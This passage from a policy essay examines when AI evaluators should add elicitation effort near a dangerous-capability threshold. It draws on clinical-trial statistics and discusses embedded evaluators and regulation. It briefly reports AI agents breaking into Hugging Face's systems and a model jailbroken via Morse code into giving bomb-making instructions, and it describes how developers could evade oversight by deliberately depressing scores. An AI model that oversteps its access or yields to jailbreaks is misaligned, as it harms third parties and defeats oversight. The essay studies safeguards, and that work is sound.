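| Only 2 points available, both gained | 4% | Under 1% | 62% | 62% |

In the second row, the dangerous model improves from 44% to only 46%. The laboratory then measures that score more precisely but still clears the model 27% of the time, almost as often as with the preset budget. In those cases, the extra work makes the laboratory more confident in a wrong verdict. The false-alarm rate is lower for the same reason, since the safe model's capability appears to be 39% instead of 45%.

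In the third row, the minimum effort already brings the dangerous model to 50%. The preset budget misses it only about 4% of the time, so escalation can't reduce the miss rate much. The false-alarm rate is high under both rules because the safe model already scores 43% on average.

An evaluator who sees a 2-point gain cannot easily tell which of these rows applies, because in both cases the model appears to have stopped improving. If the same package had produced large gains on similar models, that would be some evidence that the package was not the reason the gain was small. Another team could also try to improve on the result, although the laboratory would have to count that work toward the cap.

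#### Weighing the two errors

In the first row of the table, escalation prevents about 30 missed crossings per 100 tests of the dangerous model and causes about 37 more false alarms per 100 tests of the safe one. Ignoring the cost of the extra testing, escalation is worthwhile for a laboratory that tests equal numbers of both if a missed crossing does at least about a quarter more harm than a false alarm. If the laboratory tests ten safe models for every dangerous one, a missed crossing would have to do more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. It may well do that much harm if the model could help attackers break into many computer systems, but this depends on the capability and the safeguards.

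#### Two simpler alternatives

The FDA's E20 draft advises sponsors who simulate an adaptive design to cover a plausible range of assumptions and to include a simpler design as a benchmark. The preset budget above is one possible benchmark, but a weak one because it includes much less elicitation.

A stronger comparison is a rule that gives every model the full package and goes straight to the 200 held-out tasks. If the package added the full 8 points, this rule would miss about 1% of models at 52% and raise false alarms on about 58% of those at 45%. The escalation rule has almost the same error rates, because most models this close to the threshold score in its zone. But with the escalation rule, the laboratory avoids the extra work on models that score below 30% or at least 50%. If most new models scored in the thirties and forties, the escalation rule would save little work.

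The laboratory could also skip the added elicitation and use a margin to allow for the points it might have added. It would clear a model only if the upper bound on its first score was below 42%, which means the model solved 34 tasks or fewer. If 8 more points were available, this rule would miss about 3% of models at 52%. But it would also fail to clear about 70% of models at 45%, or about 96% if only 2 more points were available. Compared with a margin, escalation mainly helps the laboratory avoid unnecessary safeguards on models whose scores would not rise much. A laboratory with no time for more testing could still protect the public with a margin.

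### Which guarantees carry over from trials

The final test keeps a guarantee like a trial's. If the package brings a model's true success rate to 50% or more, the final test will clear the model no more than about 5% of the time. How the laboratory chose the zone doesn't affect this limit, because the first score only determines whether the final test takes place and is not part of its result. The guarantee holds only if the engineers choose their method before seeing any held-out results and run the final test only once.

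This also lets evaluators depart from the rule safely, but only by doing more work than it requires. They can escalate a model that scored 25 because something in its transcripts worried them, and the 5% limit on the final test will still hold. But they cannot skip the extra work on a model that scored 35, because they would then be clearing it without the test that provides the protection.

Models that score below the zone have no such guarantee. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks after the minimum effort but could solve 55% with the full package. About 46% of the time, it will score 29 or less and the laboratory will clear it without further testing. The table of chances above puts a model with that score well below the threshold only because it assumes a typical gain of 8 points. In a trial, by contrast, the false-positive limit holds even if the assumed effect of the drug is wrong.

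The weighted test does not carry over either, because it assumes that the results before and after the interim analysis measure the same thing. Suppose the model solves 42 of the first 100 tasks and then, with better tools, 92 of the 200 held-out tasks. The held-out score is 46%, with an upper bound of about 52%, so the laboratory does not clear the model. Pooling all 300 results lowers the score to 44.7% and the upper bound to about 49%, so the laboratory would clear the model by averaging in results from the inferior tools. Fixed weights would not prevent this, because they correct for changes in the number of tasks, not in what the model can do.

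Weighted tests and e-values are still useful for repeat runs. The laboratory could use either method to plan for the option of adding held-out tasks after an unclear result, provided that the model, prompts and tools stayed the same. A second round of added elicitation would need a new set of held-out tasks and another allowance for the extra chance of error.

The final test also covers only the elicitation methods in the package. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Its example is a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a problem nobody discovered until after its release. If an evaluator's package had left out Morse code, more tasks would not have revealed the problem.

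## Should evaluators be required to add effort near a threshold?

A mandatory rule is easiest to defend if it restricts only the decision to clear a model. A developer whose model scores near the threshold must then either carry out the added elicitation or apply the stricter safeguards. The three main alternatives, which suit different circumstances, are a preset elicitation budget for every model, maximum elicitation effort for every model, and immediate safeguards for any model that scores near the threshold.

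Nobody appears to have proposed an escalation rule, so the arguments for and against one here come from reasoning about the invented laboratory's case. This section attributes a position to a source only where it names that source.

### A preset budget for every model

The strongest argument for a preset budget is that nobody can change the amount of elicitation effort after seeing the score. This prevents a developer from stopping early because it likes the result so far, and an evaluator from continuing until the model reaches the threshold.

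A fixed commitment may also make outside testing more likely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare fixed, flexible and continuous reviews of a developer's internal systems. A fixed length lets the developer plan staff time and security supervision and lets the evaluators plan their other work, so both may be more willing to take part.

The drawback is that evaluators miss more crossings. For the invented laboratory's 52% model, they would miss the crossing nearly a third of the time. Charnock and colleagues see a similar fault in fixed-length reviews. Evaluators can run out of time, and a hard deadline may discourage them from pursuing an important, unexpected finding.

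An escalation rule, however, makes models harder to compare. Suppose two developers use the laboratory's rule. One model solves 28 of the first 100 tasks, and its developer clears it. The other solves 31, gets the added elicitation and ends up at 47%. The final scores differ by 19 points, although the first scores differed by only 3, well within the margin of error of about 13 points for the difference.

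Developers can fix most of this by also publishing the score at the common minimum effort, much as ARC Prize publishes scores under two harnesses. Readers still wouldn't know what the first model would have scored with the full package, but they wouldn't have known that under a preset budget either.

A preset budget is the best choice when larger budgets have stopped raising scores on similar tests, or when every current model is far below the threshold. It is a poor choice for hacking tests, where larger budgets still raise scores.

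### Maximum effort in every evaluation

A developer could give every model the full package. A model that scored badly at first would then still get the better tools, so the developer couldn't avoid them by aiming for a first score below the zone. The developer also wouldn't have to guess in advance how much the package would raise a score.

The staff needed depends on how much effort counts as the maximum. The hypothetical package includes two weeks of work by two engineers. A developer that tested six models a year for five dangerous capabilities would need 30 packages, or 120 engineer-weeks, about the full-time work of two or three people. A large AI company could easily staff that. But if matching a well-funded attacker took ten engineers three months per test, the same 30 tests would occupy 75 engineers all year.

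Skilled evaluators are scarcer outside the companies. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous external evaluations. If one of them spends three months on a model with almost no chance of reaching the threshold, it has less time for a model that might. Maximum effort on every model is therefore best when the full package takes little work or there are few models to test, and an escalation rule becomes more attractive as the package gets bigger.

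#### Could enough effort push any model over?

One objection to both maximum effort and an escalation rule is that almost any model might cross a threshold with enough help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is complete. It says that putting in more effort than a likely attacker would is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and it leaves the right amount as an open question.

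The objection is correct if the threshold is defined only as a model that can solve half the tasks. Engineers could then write most of an attack into the harness and leave the model to fill in the last step, so the score would mainly measure the engineers' ability.

The solution is to state the permitted effort in the threshold itself. For example, the laboratory could say that a model crosses the threshold if it solves half the tasks in one attempt each, with at most 50 million tokens per task, publicly available tools and four engineer-weeks of preparation. A model that needs more help than this would by definition be below the threshold, however high it scores with that help.

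The developer would have to revise these limits over time, since a token limit based on what attackers can afford this year will be too low if tokens become cheaper.

### Safeguards without more testing

A developer can also apply the safeguards as soon as a score comes near the threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done in some cases. This protects the public immediately, even if there is no time for more tests. The main drawback is that some safe models get safeguards they do not need. A model might refuse to analyse a malicious program for a security engineer, or a biologist's ordinary questions might set off a filter. The developer also learns nothing more about how close the model is to the threshold.

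If the developer is going to apply safeguards anyway, added elicitation may be a waste of money. For the invented laboratory, whether the package is worth buying depends on the first score. The table shows the chance that the laboratory would clear a model after the package and the final test, and how expensive the safeguards must be, relative to the package, for the package to be worth buying. As before, the expected gain is 8 points with a standard deviation of 4. The calculation leaves out the harm from clearing a dangerous model by mistake.

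| Tasks solved out of 100 | Verdict under the preset budget | Chance of clearing the model after the package | Safeguards must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Clear | 81% | 1.2 times the package |
| 35 | Clear | 57% | 1.8 times |
| 41 | Clear | 26% | 3.9 times |
| 42 | Do not clear | 21% | 4.7 times |
| 45 | Do not clear | 12% | 8.7 times |
| 49 | Do not clear | 4% | 25 times |

The package will probably save the developer from applying unnecessary safeguards if the model solved 30 tasks, but there is only a 1-in-25 chance of this if it solved 49. At 49, the developer should usually apply the safeguards straight away. Requiring the package first would waste money and could delay the protection, so the rule should let a developer skip the package by accepting the safeguards.

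Applying safeguards immediately is the best policy when they add little burden, for instance because the developer already uses them on its previous model. Testing is more valuable at a level such as OpenAI's Critical, where the safeguards can interrupt work on the model.

### A mandatory rule, and how developers could avoid it

The case for an escalation rule is that it directs effort to models whose verdict could still change, and requires that effort even from a developer who would rather stop. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) supports part of this case by advising evaluators to measure a capability both at the level where it becomes dangerous and within a margin of that level. But this advice is about task difficulty and doesn't cover how much elicitation to do.

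The rule depends on the estimated gain, and it also cannot make the tasks more realistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Added elicitation might show that a model can solve more of the laboratory's hacking tasks, but real networks could still be easier or harder to attack.

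#### Scoring just below the zone

A developer who knows that the zone starts at 30 can try to score 29 or lower. If its model's true success rate after the minimum effort is 35%, it has about a 12% chance of scoring that low by luck. If its engineers leave a tool half working and the rate drops to 30%, the chance rises to 46%. The developer could also obtain five independent first scores and report only the lowest. At a true rate of 35%, this would give it a 48% chance of avoiding the zone.

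The best defence is for outside evaluators to run the first test and keep a record of every run. They could also keep the lower limit of the zone confidential, as a drug trial's sponsor can do with the rule for adding patients. They could deposit the limit with a third party beforehand and publish it later, to show that they hadn't moved it after seeing the score. But a developer that had several models tested could roughly infer the limit from which ones received extra elicitation, so confidentiality would help less over time.

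A developer could also enter the zone and then choose a weak package. A fixed minimum package would prevent the crudest version of this, as long as evaluators could add methods to it but the developer could not remove any. The engineers could still apply good methods badly, so the evaluators could ask them to use the package on an older model first. If the package once raised that model's score by 8 points and now raises it by 2, the engineers are probably using it badly.

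#### Release dates

Time is a practical problem for any rule that adds work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Yet outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat failed runs. Longer access uses more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model could also change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version.

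The invented package takes ten business days of engineering, so it would fit within the Code's 20 days but not within a week. The laboratory could start earlier by developing its methods on a version of the model saved during training, then run only the scored tests on the final version. It could also release the model on time with the stricter safeguards, finish the package afterwards and remove those safeguards if the model passed. The rule would therefore delay only a developer that wanted to release its model without those safeguards and had not left time for the tests needed to justify doing so.

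### Who should trigger the extra work?

A drug's sponsor wants its trial to succeed, so it may add patients too freely after a promising result. An AI developer usually wants its model to stay below the threshold, because crossing it leads to delays and expensive safeguards. In most cases, then, the danger is that the developer will put too little effort into elicitation. Exceptions include a company that wants to advertise its model's hacking skills to network defenders.

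If the rule were voluntary, this preference would lead developers to use it on the wrong models. The preset standard already clears a model that solves 41 tasks or fewer, so the developer has nothing to gain from more elicitation and might lose the clearance. The standard does not clear a model that solves 42, so the package gives the developer a second chance to clear it. Developers would therefore do the extra work on models they already had to treat as dangerous, and skip it on models they were about to release without safeguards.

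Existing policies leave much of the choice to the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI promises deeper third-party testing only if the company decides it is needed, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic similarly decides for itself whether it has redacted a risk report heavily enough to require an outside review, according to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

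The closest published idea to a mandatory trigger is in the paper on embedded assessments, where Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators could agree in advance on events that would prompt a new review of how a company uses AI internally. Their examples include a major increase in capability, more computing time or tools for the model, and the failure of a safety control, but not a score near a threshold. They warn that many of these events would be visible only inside the company, so evaluators would depend on the developer to report them, and that the two might disagree about whether a review was necessary.

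A score is harder to dispute. If outside evaluators run the first test, they know the result as soon as the developer does, and a score of 38 is clearly between 30 and 49. Outside evaluators could also run the final test. Between the two tests, they would probably need help from the developer's own engineers, who know the model best but have a reason not to try too hard. The developer could offset this by paying its engineers a bonus for every extra task the model solves.

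### Can outside evaluators hold a developer to the rule?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing access" for its evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access. These commitments concern access, so a developer would have to commit separately to how much elicitation to do.

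Permanent access would still make an escalation rule easier to apply, because evaluators could start the package as soon as a score fell in the zone. At present they may have to negotiate for extra time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The extra time improved the evidence, but OpenAI had to agree to it.

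The two organisations stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. If a rule already required more work at a certain score, evaluators would not have to ask for it as a favour or worry about seeming difficult.

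#### Money and other business

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations and researchers, sets out what would make embedded evaluators credible. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The evaluators should control what they write, and their funding should be secure even if their conclusions are unflattering. The ban on payments that depend on findings would rule out bonuses to outside evaluators for extra tasks solved, so a developer could offer such bonuses only to its own staff.

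On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from the consulting company Accenture, through Accenture's AI business, Faculty. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators.

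Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, while the nonprofits it was discussing trials with would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and Anthropic has said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on its Claude models. This looks like the kind of commercial tie the letter warns against. If Faculty's extra tests delayed a major release, Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee, though the tie does not show that Faculty would soften a finding.

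Critics also question the independence of nonprofit evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have close funding and staff ties to the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, also by Bak-Coleman, adds that the Forum's independence standard cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill, and sets the goal of making evaluators' access and finances secure regardless of what they find.

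Charnock and colleagues suggest three measures that would partly address the problem: rotating evaluators between reviews, requiring them to wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, and making them disclose conflicts of interest. But new evaluators take time to learn a developer's systems, and a waiting period could make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts. An escalation rule also reduces the problem by giving evaluators less freedom to decide that a close result needs no further work.

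#### What the public would find out

To check whether a developer followed the rule, outsiders need to know that the score fell in the zone, what the package included and how the model performed afterwards. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

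Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. If an evaluation uses an escalation rule, the agreement should list a few facts that the developer can never redact, including both scores, since neither would reveal how the model works.

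Evaluators may also depend on staff to tell them about problems missing from the records, such as a tool that engineers deliberately left broken. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, employees are less likely to report a weak setup if they are unsure whether they are allowed to.

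A developer can also avoid outside tests altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. If outside testing is voluntary, even a strict rule for adding effort near a threshold applies only to developers who agree to the first test.

### Should the rule be a law?

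Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Such a law could include an escalation rule, but the rule's details would be hard to get right.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation of poorly understood risks could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that mature research could take decades. He recommends that companies adopt imperfect practices early and revise them often. Anthropic dropped the numerical elicitation targets in its first policy after about a year, which supports this caution. A law that fixed the zone at 30 to 49 tasks, or the package at 50 million tokens, would probably go out of date just as quickly.

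A law could instead require each developer to write its own escalation rule, have an outside evaluator approve it before testing begins, and follow it for that model. The developer could revise the rule for its next model, but not for a model whose score it had already seen. It would have a reason to propose a narrow zone, so the evaluator should compare the proposal with the gains that added elicitation had produced on earlier models. Few such measurements exist, so the first zones would be partly guesswork. Each model that went through the package would provide another measurement for setting later zones.
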